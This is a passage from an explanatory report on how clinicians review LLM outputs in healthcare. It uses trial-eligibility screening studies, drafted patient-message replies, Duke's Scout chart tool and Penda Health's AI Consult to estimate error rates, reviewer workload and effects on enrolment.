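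Clinicians took a similar amount of time in both orders, 631 seconds per case with the AI first and 688 with it second. The gap grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded clinicians who had not followed the instructions. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial with the same vignettes, found no significant benefit from access to ordinary GPT-4. Everett and colleagues credit their structured workflow for the improvement, but their participants were also more familiar with LLMs. Only 8% had never used one, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

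### Writing down an answer first

*Trusting the Tool* describes a stricter version called cognitive forcing, in which people must commit to a decision before they see the AI's recommendation. It cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but it clearly doesn't eliminate the problem. The physicians in the CORA study and the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* all recorded their own answer first. The physicians still deferred to CORA in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong, and the tumour experts made more harmful switches than helpful ones.

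A recorded answer also reveals disagreements that nobody would otherwise know about. If the coordinator writes "excluded" and the software's label is "not excluded", the case can go to the investigator instead of depending on whether the coordinator sticks to that answer.

If the coordinator has to answer every criterion from the full chart, the software saves no reading time on the flagged charts. A hospital could limit the requirement to the criteria that protect patients from harm. If Ruth's trial had three of these and each took two minutes, 50 flagged charts would take five hours instead of nearly 17. The evidence for this remedy comes from exam questions, images and other controlled tasks, and it may not apply to a long chart in which finding the relevant note is most of the work.

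### A second model as checker

A second model can check every output without tiring and direct reviewers to the ones most likely to be wrong. In the example with 50 errors among 1,000 outputs, suppose the second model flags 70% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones. A person then reviews about 83 outputs, of which 35 are wrong. That is an error rate of 42%, far above the break-even point of 6.25%.

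If the reviewer still corrects 60% of wrong outputs and overturns 4% of correct ones, they will fix 21 errors and introduce two. The number of errors falls from 50 to 31, including 15 that the second model misses and nobody reviews. When the same person reviews everything, it rises to 58. At 20 minutes per output, the review takes about 28 hours instead of 333. The estimate is probably optimistic, because correct outputs that a model flags tend to be difficult cases, which a person is also more likely to get wrong.

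This works only if the second model is independent. If it receives only the passages the first model retrieved, it will also miss the note about Ruth's spinal radiotherapy. It may also defer to the first answer, as GPT-4 did to the clinicians in Everett's trial. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether LLMs that look for security flaws in software rely too much on another program's assurances. One of its remedies, borrowed from research on people, is to have the model commit to its own answer before it sees the other result. A hospital could do the same by having the second model search Ruth's chart from scratch.

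The traffic-light trial is the closest test of this arrangement with physicians, but it used vignettes. Every case also still went to a physician, so the trial did not test whether a hospital can safely skip physician review of the cases that the second model passes.

### Two human readers

Adding a second person can improve or worsen results, depending on who is allowed to overturn the software. The table uses the same invented reviewer (d = 60%, f = 4%) and assumes that readers make independent errors.

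| Arrangement | Wrong outputs corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Errors left per 1,000 | Chart readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| One reader | 30 | 38 | 58 | 1,000 |
| Two readers, either can overturn | 42 | 74 | 82 | 1,932 |
| Two readers, both must agree to overturn | 18 | 2 | 34 | 1,068 |
| Two readers, a third settles disagreements | 32 | 4 | 22 | 2,097 |

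Letting either reader overturn the software catches the most wrong outputs, but it also leaves the most errors overall, because two people overturn nearly twice as many correct outputs as one. Requiring both readers to agree adds only about 23 hours to the first reader's 333, since the second reader needs to open only the 68 charts that the first wants to overturn. However, it corrects only 18 of the 50 wrong outputs. Adding a third reader to settle disagreements gives the best overall results but takes about 700 hours.

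The best rule also depends on the harm at stake. At enrolment, a hospital might let either reader stop a patient from receiving the drug, even if this wrongly excludes some patients. At prescreening, it might require two people to agree before removing a patient the software has flagged.

Real readers are less independent than those in the table. The same convincing citation may mislead both, and a second reader who knows that a colleague has overruled the software may go along with the colleague. The second reader should therefore see the chart without the first reader's decision, preferably mixed in with charts for which the first reader accepted the software's output. Researchers already do something similar when they set a reference standard, as the oncologists did in PANCR-AI. But PANCR-AI used double reading to score the models and did not test whether it helps reviewers catch a model's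 mistakes.

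## Whether saved review time becomes more enrolled patients

Extra readers and independent checks take up staff time that the software is supposed to free. How much time it frees depends mostly on how many ineligible patients it flags. The saved time benefits a trial only if more patients enrol, or enrol sooner, as a result.

### The workload for 10,000 patients

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients for one trial, and 200 of them (2%) are eligible. Software with 90% sensitivity flags 180 of the eligible patients and misses 20. With 95% specificity, it also flags 490 (5%) of the 9,800 ineligible patients. The coordinator then has 670 charts to check. At ten minutes each, this takes about 112 hours, compared with about 1,667 hours to read all 10,000.

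| Specificity | Ineligible patients flagged | All patients flagged | Share of flagged who are eligible | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98 | 278 | 65% | 46 |
| 98% | 196 | 376 | 48% | 63 |
| 95% | 490 | 670 | 27% | 112 |
| 90% | 980 | 1,160 | 16% | 193 |
| 80% | 1,960 | 2,140 | 8% | 357 |

Each percentage point of specificity lost adds 98 charts to the workload, or about 16 hours, while each point of sensitivity gained adds two charts, or 20 minutes. Finding more eligible patients takes a lot of extra time only because a looser setting usually flags more ineligible ones too. If raising sensitivity to 95% lowered specificity to 90%, the coordinator would read 500 more charts to find ten more eligible patients, or more than eight hours of reading for each one.

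The comparison with 1,667 hours overstates the time the software saves, because few research teams would read 10,000 charts. For a team with fixed hours, the main benefit is finding more eligible patients. In 112 hours without the software, a coordinator could read 670 charts in random order and would find about 13 eligible patients, compared with 180 using the software.

In a test that Cleveland Clinic describes, software flagged 46 of nearly 1,500 patients, and human reviewers upheld 43 of the matches. The team judged 30 of the flagged patients ready to recruit. Reviewing the 46 flagged charts at ten minutes each would take less than eight hours. Physicians also read a random 200 of the 1,446 rejected charts and disagreed with two of the rejections. If both patients were eligible, the software missed about 14 people, but an estimate based on two cases is imprecise, and the true number could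 be anywhere from about two to 50.

### A randomized trial with equal staff hours

MAPS-LLM, a trial published in *JAMA* in 2025, tested how many more patients a team finds and enrols in the same hours when AI assists with screening. It screened patients for COPILOT-HF, a trial of a programme to get people with heart failure onto the best available treatment. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Manual Versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening Using Large-Language Models (MAPS-LLM)*, a database query first picked out potentially eligible heart failure patients at Mass General Brigham. The researchers then randomly assigned 2,242 of them to AI-assisted screening and 2,234 to manual screening.

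*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Trials*, a set of slides by Blood, one of the trial's senior authors, explains that staff had the same number of screening hours each week for both groups. In the AI group, RECTIFIER checked one inclusion criterion and 12 exclusion criteria against the notes, and staff then briefly reviewed only the charts it had marked as eligible. RECTIFIER had been at least 97.9% accurate on every criterion in its earlier test. In the manual group, staff read the charts themselves. Eligible patients from both groups went into a shared pool, and a staff member who had not screened them phoned to invite them. Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* adds that the callers did not know which method had found each patient.

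The team found 458 eligible patients with RECTIFIER and 284 without it. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) reports these as 20.4% and 12.7% of the patients assigned to each group, with a hazard ratio of 1.78. This ratio compares how quickly something happens in two groups, so staff identified eligible patients about 78% faster with the software.

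Enrolment also rose, from 19 patients to 35, a ratio of about 1.8. Because the counts are small, a rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio is wide, running from 1.05, which is almost no effect, to 3.2. Ozan Unlu, the lead author, said that AI could almost halve the time a trial takes to complete enrolment. That would follow only if screening hours limit enrolment and there are enough patients left to screen.

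### More charts or better judgments

The participant flow suggests that the team found more eligible patients with RECTIFIER because it assessed more charts. Blood lists eligibility rates separately for men and women, and they are nearly the same in both arms. With manual screening, 21.7% of women and 21.6% of men were eligible, compared with 20.7% of women and 21.4% of men with AI. But the manual arm had 284 eligible patients out of 2,234, or about 13%, so the listed rates must exclude patients whose charts nobody had yet assessed. Dividing 284 by about 21.7% gives roughly 1,300 assessed charts in the manual arm. The same calculation gives between 2,100 and 2,200 in the AI arm.

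The AI arm therefore covered about 1.6 to 1.7 times as many charts as the manual arm and produced 1.6 times as many eligible patients, so the larger number of charts explains essentially all of the gain. The share of eligible patients who enrolled also differed little, at about 7.6% in the AI arm and 6.7% in the manual arm. At the manual arm's rate, the AI arm's 458 eligible patients would have produced about 31 enrolments instead of 35.

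About 900 patients in the manual arm were still waiting for review when the screening period ended. If staff had continued at the same rate, they would have found about 200 more eligible patients and ended with slightly more than the AI arm had. RECTIFIER therefore seems to have found eligible patients sooner, but not to have found any that staff would have missed given enough time. That speed is still valuable to a trial with a deadline. The results may even understate the gain, because the AI arm had almost run out of charts to review.

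Similar eligibility rates don't prove that the two methods were equally accurate. Staff never reviewed the patients RECTIFIER rejected, and the trial compared the two arms' decisions without an independent reference standard for each chart. One method could have missed more eligible patients but reached a similar total by wrongly accepting more ineligible ones.

The equal hours also help explain why review time fell in MAPS-LLM but not in the Parikh trial. Parikh's coordinators reviewed every chart with the software's annotations beside it, whereas MAPS-LLM staff did not open the charts that RECTIFIER had rejected, which were probably most of them. The database query also helped by raising the share of eligible patients to about one in five before RECTIFIER screened anyone. At the overall sensitivity and specificity from RECTIFIER's earlier test (92.3% and 93.9%), about 80% of the patients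 it flagged in such a group would be eligible, compared with 27% in the example of 10,000 patients.

The ASCO Post's *LLM Tool Significantly Reduces Participant Screening Burdens, Improves Enrollment* describes a similar result for Synapsis AI, an LLM system used to recruit for a phase III trial in polycythemia vera, a blood cancer. The team screened and enrolled more patients with it than with standard methods. MAPS-LLM is stronger evidence because it held staff hours constant and assigned patients at random.

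### Subgroups and commercial interests

No subgroup difference in MAPS-LLM was statistically significant; the smallest P value was 0.137, for Hispanic patients. The table uses figures from Blood's slides to show the share of patients found eligible in each group. The last two rows use an index of how deprived a patient's neighbourhood is compared with others in the state.

| Group | With AI | Manual | Difference (percentage points) |
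|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 18.3% | 9.4% | +8.9 |
| Non-Hispanic | 21.9% | 21.7% | +0.2 |
| Black | 17.1% | 14.3% | +2.8 |
| Asian | 23.5% | 27.3% | −3.8 |
| White | 22.4% | 21.6% | +0.8 |
| Least deprived fifth | 24.4% | 22.1% | +2.3 |
| Most deprived fifth | 23.7% | 24.2% | −0.5 |

The numbers are too small to support the slides' conclusion that tools like RECTIFIER can promote equitable recruitment. About 88% of the patients were white. Only 101 Hispanic patients were in the manual arm, and if staff assessed about 60 of their charts, the 9.4% rate represents five or six people. RECTIFIER might have doubled the rate for Hispanic patients, or the difference might be due to chance. The comparison also can't show whether RECTIFIER missed eligible patients more often in one group than in another, because nobody checked its rejections.

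Blood has the most at stake of the three researchers with shares in AIwithCare, which sells generative AI for clinical trials. He is also the company's co-founder and chief executive, according to Informa Connect's *AI x Next Generation Clinical Trials*. His slides list a pending patent on retrieval-augmented generation for medical data, the technique RECTIFIER uses. The study was funded by the Accelerator for Clinical Transformation, a Mass General Brigham group of which he is associate director. Random assignment and callers who did not know which arm a patient was in protect the enrolment result from bias fairly well. The eligibility result is more open to bias because the staff who screened a chart necessarily knew whether RECTIFIER had screened it first. Researchers with no stake in the product would need to repeat the trial at another hospital system.

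### Which trials merit consideration

MAPS-LLM recruited for one trial, whereas TrialGPT 2.0 starts with a patient. Its developers changed the question from whether the patient may qualify for a trial to whether the trial is worth considering. The LLM scores each trial's fit from 0 to 100 using the eligibility criteria and the hospital's own priorities, such as preferring treatment trials to diagnostic ones. Trials that score above 90 are labeled "Highly Recommended", those from 80 to 90 "Possible Match", and the rest "Low Fit". Missing information that screening tests could supply lowers a separate confidence rating instead of ruling the trial out.

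Fang and colleagues tested the system on 288 past cases from five American recruitment programmes. In four of the programmes, clinicians judged up to ten highly recommended trials per patient. They considered 87% of these trials suitable based on eligibility and 83% worth recommending.

The fifth programme, at the National Cancer Institute, provides better evidence about human review. It had only nine trials, so clinicians could judge all nine for each of 100 patients. Two clinicians each reviewed every patient, one with the software's output and one without, and swapped roles halfway. The software cut the average decision time per patient by 55.0%, from 129.8 seconds to 58.4.

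The saving is just over a minute per patient, or about two hours for all 100. The times leave out reading the patient's notes. If that took five minutes, the whole review would fall from about 7.2 minutes to 6, a saving of 17%. Surveyed users of the web version rated perceived efficiency lowest of eight items, with an average of 3.85 out of 5.

Accuracy barely changed. Clinicians' ratings matched the reference labels on 94.0% of patient-trial pairs with assistance and 94.2% without it, while the software's ratings alone matched on 89.0%. The reference labels partly came from the same clinicians' answers, which favours the clinicians in the comparison with the software. The kinds of error differed. Clinicians gave the top rating to a clearly unsuitable trial once with assistance and 14 times without it. They gave the lowest rating to a suitable trial four times with assistance and twice without.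 These counts are too small to conclude much about the second kind of error, but nobody at a later step is likely to catch it.

### Six months in a tumour board

TrialGPT 2.0 alone found 37 (69%) of the 54 trials that the University of Illinois tumour board recommended for its 27 patients. The board's usual search had found at least one recommended trial for 11 patients, and adding the software raised this to 21.

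The most important part of this result is the ten patients who would otherwise have had no trial to consider. An extra suggestion may change nothing for a patient who already has three.

Reading through the extra options took the board time. TrialGPT 2.0 proposed 339 trials, or nearly 13 per patient, and the board recommended 45 of them (13.3%). Only 12 were ineligible. The board considered the other 282 eligible but not worth recommending, for example because standard treatment looked better, the patient was too frail for an intensive regimen, or the evidence linking the drug to the tumour's mutation was thin. If only eligibility had been scored, nearly all 339 would have counted as successes. The 13.3% is far below the 83% in the retrospective test, but reviewers in that test judged only the system's top suggestions, one by one, while the board was choosing a few trials to pursue.

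Counting the trials that each search found for the same patients didn't require randomization, but without it several things remain uncertain. Reviewers who knew that software was also searching may have searched less thoroughly, which would exaggerate the software's contribution. A second specialist searching independently might also have found many of the 37 trials. And a longer list may have led the board to recommend more trials per patient without making any patient more likely to join one.

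Fang and colleagues did not measure referrals, consent or enrolment. Some of the recommended trials may not lead to enrolment. In one case, the software rejected a trial because the patient had received another treatment after a particular drug, which the protocol did not allow. Clinicians kept the trial. The board could reasonably discuss it, but the investigator might still have to turn the patient away.

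A randomized test would assign some patients to the usual board and others to the board with software, then count how many in each group enrolled. If 10% enrolled with the usual board and 20% with the software, the test would need about 200 patients per group, or 400 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 27 patients every six months, one tumour board would take more than seven years to reach that total, so several hospitals would have to take part.

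### A large trial with no effect on enrolment

A much larger randomized trial had already measured enrolment and found no benefit. *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* (Mazor, Farhat and colleagues, 2025) followed 20,707 patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston whose tumour DNA had been sequenced. For two-thirds of them, oncologists would get an email listing matching trials when AI detected that the cancer had progressed and the patient was likely to change treatment. The other third were controls.

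The trial used two models that the researchers had trained for specific tasks, not a general-purpose LLM. One was trained on 31,196 imaging reports to recognise progression, and the other on 377,221 reports to predict a new treatment within 30 days. Each produced a probability. MatchMiner, the institute's matching tool, then matched patients to trials using structured genetic data.

Enrolment was 2.20% with the emails and 2.03% without them. The difference was 0.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.58), so the emails might have raised enrolment by up to about a quarter. Most patients never triggered an alert, which dilutes any effect in the overall figures. But among the 2,127 patients whom the models identified as ready for a trial at least once, enrolment was 18.05% in the email group and 18.50% in the control group.

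The model's predictions of new treatment scored 0.85, a good result on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the chosen threshold, the model found 52% of the treatment changes, but only 35% of its positive predictions were correct. New treatment followed only 9.5% of imaging reports, so even at a specificity of 90%, false alarms outnumbered correct positive predictions, as in trial matching.

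Human review did not increase enrolment, because removing poor matches does not add patients to a trial. For half of the email group, a research assistant checked each patient's record before the email went out and withheld 269 of 1,158 emails (23.2%). The most common reasons were uncontrolled brain metastases and no measurable tumour, both of which rule patients out of most trials. Enrolment was no higher in this half than in the half without the check.

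*TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* gives the model's score as 0.91 and attributes the lack of effect largely to the 23.2% of notifications that were rejected. The primary paper does not support that explanation, because the rejections happened in only half of the email group, before any doctor saw the emails, and enrolment was the same in both halves.

Mazor and colleagues suggest instead that oncologists at a major research centre already knew the trials in their own specialty. The emails also arrived two to three days after the scan, and some patients may have started another treatment by then. The number of emails seems unlikely to be the cause, since 151 doctors received 2,136 over 17 months, or less than one a month each on average, although these added to the many other messages they received.

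Yaacov, Levi and Peled (2026), in *From matching to facilitation*, read the trial as a sign that matching accuracy is no longer a main obstacle to enrolment, which goes further than the evidence. MatchMiner matched patients to trials on genetics, but a full protocol has many other criteria, and the research assistant's rejections show that these often mattered. The trial shows that well-timed emails about genetically matched trials did little to increase enrolment at one expert centre. A system that read the full protocol, or one in a community hospital where doctors know of fewer trials, might do better.

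Who acts on a match may affect enrollment more than the model does. In MAPS-LLM, each eligible patient was referred to a staff member whose job was to phone them and offer the trial. At Dana-Farber, the match went to an oncologist who had to find time to read it, judge it and raise it with the patient. The two trials also differed in disease, software and type of study, so this explanation is a guess.

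Dana-Farber has registered a follow-up trial with 70,000 participants, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Activate AI Driven Clinical Trial Trial Information and Viability Assessment Tool*. Oncologists in the control group can look up each patient's options in a newer system, MatchMiner-AI, and those in the other group also receive emails. The trial will test whether the emails help, but not whether the matching does, because both groups have access to it.

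### What happens after a match

Even if the software correctly matches Ruth to the trial at her hospital, the trial may have no place for her. *Identifying oncology clinical trial candidates using artificial intelligence predictions of treatment change* (Kehl, Mazor and colleagues) reports that lack of places was one reason matches did not lead to enrollment in the pilot for the Dana-Farber trial. In *Why AI-Based Clinical Trial Matching Has Yet to Solve the Problem*, a 2026 article from ASCO AI in Oncology, an oncologist describes how parts of trials constantly open and close and amendments change the criteria midway. Checking for a free place before anyone reads Ruth's chart would save the coordinator time, but only if somebody keeps the list of trials current.

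Distance can rule out a trial that suits Ruth medically. If she lives two hours away and the trial requires weekly visits, she would spend four hours a week travelling and have extra blood tests and scans. She may also need someone to come with her. Yaacov and colleagues point out that this burden falls on people who are already ill.

Her oncologist's time is also short. According to Yaacov and colleagues, a typical consent discussion takes 60 to 90 minutes, while a clinic appointment lasts 15 to 20. Before that discussion, the oncologist has to find out how long Ruth must wait after her last treatment, whether she needs a biopsy and whom to call. ASCO AI in Oncology notes that this work is unpaid in community practice, where doctors' pay depends on how many patients they see.

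Ruth can also decline to join the trial. She may fear being assigned to the comparison group, prefer a treatment with known effects, or want to spend less of her remaining time in hospital. Her refusal isn't a failure of the system if she has understood the offer.

Researchers disagree about how much these later steps matter compared with finding patients. *TrialTriage* calls inefficient identification the dominant barrier, citing studies in which 55% to 80% of eligible patients agreed to join when invited. But doctors probably invite patients who they think can travel and are likely to accept, so patients found through a database search should agree less often. In MAPS-LLM, fewer than 8% of the patients found eligible had enrolled.

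In the example of 10,000 patients, the software finds 180 who are eligible. Suppose doctors mention the trial to half of them, 55% to 80% of those patients agree to join, and 75% of those who agree pass the formal screening tests (*TrialTriage* cites a failure rate of about 25% at that stage). Between 37 and 54 patients would enrol. Perfect sensitivity would add four to six more. Getting doctors to mention the trial to 60% of the patients found, instead of half, would add seven to 11. If the trial has only 30 places left, neither change would add anyone, though both could fill the places sooner.

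Yaacov and colleagues, who build matching tools themselves, want AI to take on more of this later work. A system could check appointment times and travel, prepare the referral before the oncologist mentions the trial, and record why patients decline. They do not test whether these proposals would raise enrolment.

Staff time still limits enrollment even if these tools work. Consent discussions with all 180 patients would take 180 to 270 hours, more than the 112 hours needed to check the flagged charts. A coordinator with spare hours could arrange transport or track down a missing scan, but could not take over the oncologist's part in deciding whether the trial is right for Ruth.

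## The same design in messages, chart summaries and consultations

Ruth's oncologist might also use an LLM to draft replies to her messages, summarise her chart or check a treatment plan during an appointment. In each case a clinician can correct or ignore the output, as a coordinator can in trial matching. How well this protects Ruth depends on how much time the clinician has, whether a later step can catch a mistake, whether the clinician already knows her, and whether the output goes directly to her.

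| Task | Time for checking | Later chance to catch an error | Reviewer's knowledge of the patient | Does the output reach the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescreening for a trial | Minutes per chart, and the chart can wait | Good for wrong inclusions, poor for wrong exclusions | Usually only the chart | No |
| Drafted reply to a message | One to four minutes per message | Poor, unless the patient notices | Often knows the patient | Yes, once the clinician sends it |
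| Chart summary | Minutes, often just before an appointment | Fair, if the clinician talks to the patient or reopens the chart | Varies | Not usually |
| Advice during a consultation | Seconds, while the patient waits | Limited once the patient leaves with a prescription | The patient is in the room | Not directly, but it can change treatment at once |

Suppose Ruth writes that her hip hurts more than it did before radiotherapy. A draft reply that recommends rest would sound reasonable to anyone who didn't know that she has a metastasis in that hip and that the bone could fracture. Her oncologist would probably see the problem immediately, but a colleague covering for the oncologist might not, and the reply would then go to Ruth without another check.

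### How a drafted reply reaches the patient

Epic, which makes electronic health record software, announced a pilot of drafted replies in April 2023. Many American health systems have since introduced the feature, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, a statement from the American Society of Nephrology.

Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, describe a system at Stanford that drafted replies to patients' messages. GPT-3.5 Turbo classified each incoming message as general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, which gave GPT-4 the message, a few facts such as the patient's age and allergies, and the last clinic note. The clinician then saw the message with GPT-4's draft and chose to start from the draft or from a blank reply. The system skipped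 messages that were not in English, had attachments or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf.

This is full approval, because nothing goes out until a clinician sends it. Rejecting the output takes less work than in trial matching. The clinician has to read Ruth's message anyway and can usually answer it without help, whereas a coordinator who distrusts the software's labels has to spend 20 minutes reviewing the chart.

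At UC San Diego, a reply that began as an AI draft carried a default statement that part of it "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the named doctor (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*). Patients can see from this statement who is responsible, but not how carefully the doctor read the draft.

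Patients are unlikely to provide the missing check. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of drafted replies. In one study, patient advisers could not tell whether a person or an AI had written 76% of the messages. Ruth might notice if a reply named the wrong hip, but she would have no reason to question advice on a dose.

### Clinicians discard most drafts

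The 162 clinicians in the Stanford pilot used an average of 20% of the drafts available to them when they replied. Clinical pharmacists in primary care used 44%, while doctors and advanced practice providers there used 15%. The 20% average counts every clinician equally, however many messages they answered. The published averages imply that clinicians started from the draft in only about 14% of the 9,621 replies that had one available.

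Other live pilots in the review by Hu and colleagues reported use rates of 12% and 17.5%. Use at the site with 17.5% later rose to 35.8%, but nurses had joined by then, so the increase may reflect who was using the drafts. Improving the prompts at that site reduced negative ratings but did not increase use. Clinicians there sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use and a near-universal need for edits across live pilots.

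Two examples from UC San Diego show what doctors change in drafts. One draft mentioned an X-ray or physical therapy as possibilities for a patient's elbow pain. The doctor kept only the opening sentence, explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury, and asked the patient to come in for an examination. Another draft offered to prescribe a dose that the pharmacy had in stock. The doctor kept the pleasantries but pointed out that the dose was fairly high and asked what the patient thought about the risk of side effects. Both drafts were fluent and on topic, but the doctors added clinical judgment, which is also the part of a draft that takes longest to check.

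### Why the drafts save little time

Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 52 physicians to receive drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 physicians who did not take part. With drafts, the time spent reading each message rose by 21.8% and replies became 17.9% longer. The time spent writing fell by 5.9%, which could be due to chance. At Stanford, the average time from opening a message to sending the reply rose by about 12 seconds, which could also be due to chance.

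A draft adds reading time to every message but can save writing time only when the clinician uses it. In the group that received drafts immediately at UC San Diego, the median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds. If physicians used one draft in five, each used draft would have to save about 25 seconds of writing to offset five extra seconds of reading on each of the five messages. Better drafts would help, and so would withholding drafts for the kinds of message on which clinicians rarely use them.

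Doctors may also spend more time editing an AI draft than they would need to write the reply themselves, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). Dartmouth researchers reached this conclusion after analysing 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors and building a tool that compares AI drafts with real replies.

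Clinicians may still feel better off. In the Stanford pilot, task load scores fell by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, and work exhaustion scores fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4. Fewer than half of the clinicians completed both surveys and the pilot had no control group, so enthusiasm for a new tool could explain some of the change. Drafts may also make replies easier to start without saving time overall.

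### When the draft contains an error

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation to test whether doctors catch mistakes in AI drafts. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area received 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians edited out the errors before "sending" the messages.

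According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. If that range applies to each of the four errors, the physicians caught only 25% to 35% of them. Physicians in the CORA study corrected a similar share of wrong answers (34%), although the tasks were quite different.

Doctors can perform worse in a simulation than in practice, because they have never met the patients and nobody will come to harm. But frequent planted errors, which appeared in more than a fifth of the drafts here, can also improve their performance by keeping them alert.

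When clinicians use few of the drafts, fewer dangerous errors reach patients. Hu and colleagues describe a test with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of GPT-4's draft replies carried a risk of severe harm or death. Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 drafts with that rate of dangerous errors, and clinicians use 20% of the drafts and miss 70% of the dangerous errors in those they use. They would send about 98 dangerous replies, compared with about 490 if they used every draft.

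The real figure is probably lower than 98, because clinicians should be less likely to start from a bad draft than from a good one. But treating high use as a sign of success is still a problem, because if a hospital persuades its staff to use twice as many drafts, they will also miss twice as many errors unless the drafts or the checking improve.

### Scout and questions about a chart

At Duke, clinicians can ask questions about a patient using Scout, an LLM system that searches the patient's notes, laboratory results and uploaded documents. It cites a source for each claim and, for notes, shows the relevant passage. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested it with 20 staff members in seven specialties.

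Senior physicians wrote a realistic task for each specialty, such as preparing a case for a tumour board, and chose ten charts they knew. Each participant completed five cases with Scout and five with the ordinary record, in random order. Anyone who already knew the patients could not take part. The physician who wrote the task scored the results from 0 to 10 without knowing which ones were produced with Scout.

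A case typically took 9.7 minutes without Scout and 6.0 minutes with it, including time spent waiting for the software, a reduction of 37.6%. Accuracy was 0.2 points higher with Scout (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 0.6), so any loss is likely to be small. Completeness was 0.8 points higher. But participants rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout, perhaps because they had not found the facts themselves.

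Parikh's coordinators saved no time with AI annotations, perhaps because their charts took much longer to review than Duke's tasks, which were meant to take five to 15 minutes. Duke's participants could also check Scout's claims against the displayed passages, and they may have searched less for evidence that Scout had left out. The completeness scores suggest that this did no harm on average, but 100 outputs with Scout are too few to reveal rare, serious omissions, and Duke was testing a system it had built.

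### An automated judge that was often wrong

Gao and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 check Scout's answers, as a possible way to monitor the system without reading every output. GPT-4.1 split each answer into separate claims and compared each with the chart. Across 70 outputs, it flagged 27 claims as unsupported by the chart and 24 as contradicting it.

The team then checked every claim in the outputs for five patients by hand. The judge had passed 170 of the 187 claims and flagged 17. All 170 were correct, but the chart supported 11 of the 17 flagged claims. In those cases, the judge had either missed evidence that Scout cited correctly or flagged a paraphrase as an error. Two of the other six flagged claims were true but lacked a proper citation.

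A hospital that relied on the judge's count would have overestimated Scout's unsupported claims in this sample by a factor of nearly three. The judge was still useful as a filter. It flagged all six unsupported claims, so a person who read only the 17 flagged claims would have found them with a tenth of the work. The five outputs contained a third of all the flags, so they were not typical, and the judge may do better or worse on the rest.

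The errors that the manual review confirmed included a kind familiar from trial matching. Scout had cited outdated information that a newer note contradicted, as in the case of Ruth's second course of radiotherapy. A judge that compares each claim with the whole chart can find such a conflict, but it is poor at detecting omissions, because it has no claim to check when Scout leaves a fact out.

During a three-month pilot, staff asked Scout 6,641 questions. More than half were requests for broad summaries, in which omissions are especially hard to notice, and 96 concerned clinical trials. Gao and colleagues believe that Scout saves even more time on trial eligibility than on the tasks they tested, but they did not measure this.

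### A model that checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, reversed the usual roles by using an LLM to check clinicians' work. Its clinical officers, who train for less time than doctors, examine the patient and make their own decisions. The LLM, called AI Consult, reads what they type and warns them when something looks wrong.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that checks clinicians' notes as they write them. When a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the record system sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern and shows only a tick. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge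 before continuing, but they can leave the decision unchanged.

In an earlier version, clinicians had to ask for feedback and did so in only about 60% of visits. The automatic version covers every visit but risks alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings because they see too many. Clinicians in the 2025 study received about 7.5 responses per visit. If each response had even an independent 2% chance of being a false red alert, about 14% of visits would include at least one.

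Much of Penda's design work therefore went into deciding when the system should interrupt. The team made missing vital signs a red alert, because a clinician can hardly choose tests without them. It relaxed the rule on missing details of the patient's history after early versions produced too many alerts. It also fixed a bug where acknowledging one alert triggered another check and sometimes another alert.

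The team first considered checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. To finish the checks before that point, the team chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models and reduced the average response time to under three seconds.

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which the arrangement worked. A clinical officer thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate led her to listen to his chest, where she heard a sound that suggested a heart defect, and a specialist confirmed the defect. The alert prompted an examination she could do in the room, without supplying a diagnosis. Such an examination tests a suggestion far better than rereading the notes does.

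### What the model misses

If the model overlooks an error in this design, the patient gets the care she would have received without it, provided that a green tick doesn't make the clinician less careful. Korom and colleagues found reason for clinicians to stay careful when they compared the model's final colour with physicians' judgements of the notes from a sample of visits. The sample included visits in which the model ran without showing the clinician its output.

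| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

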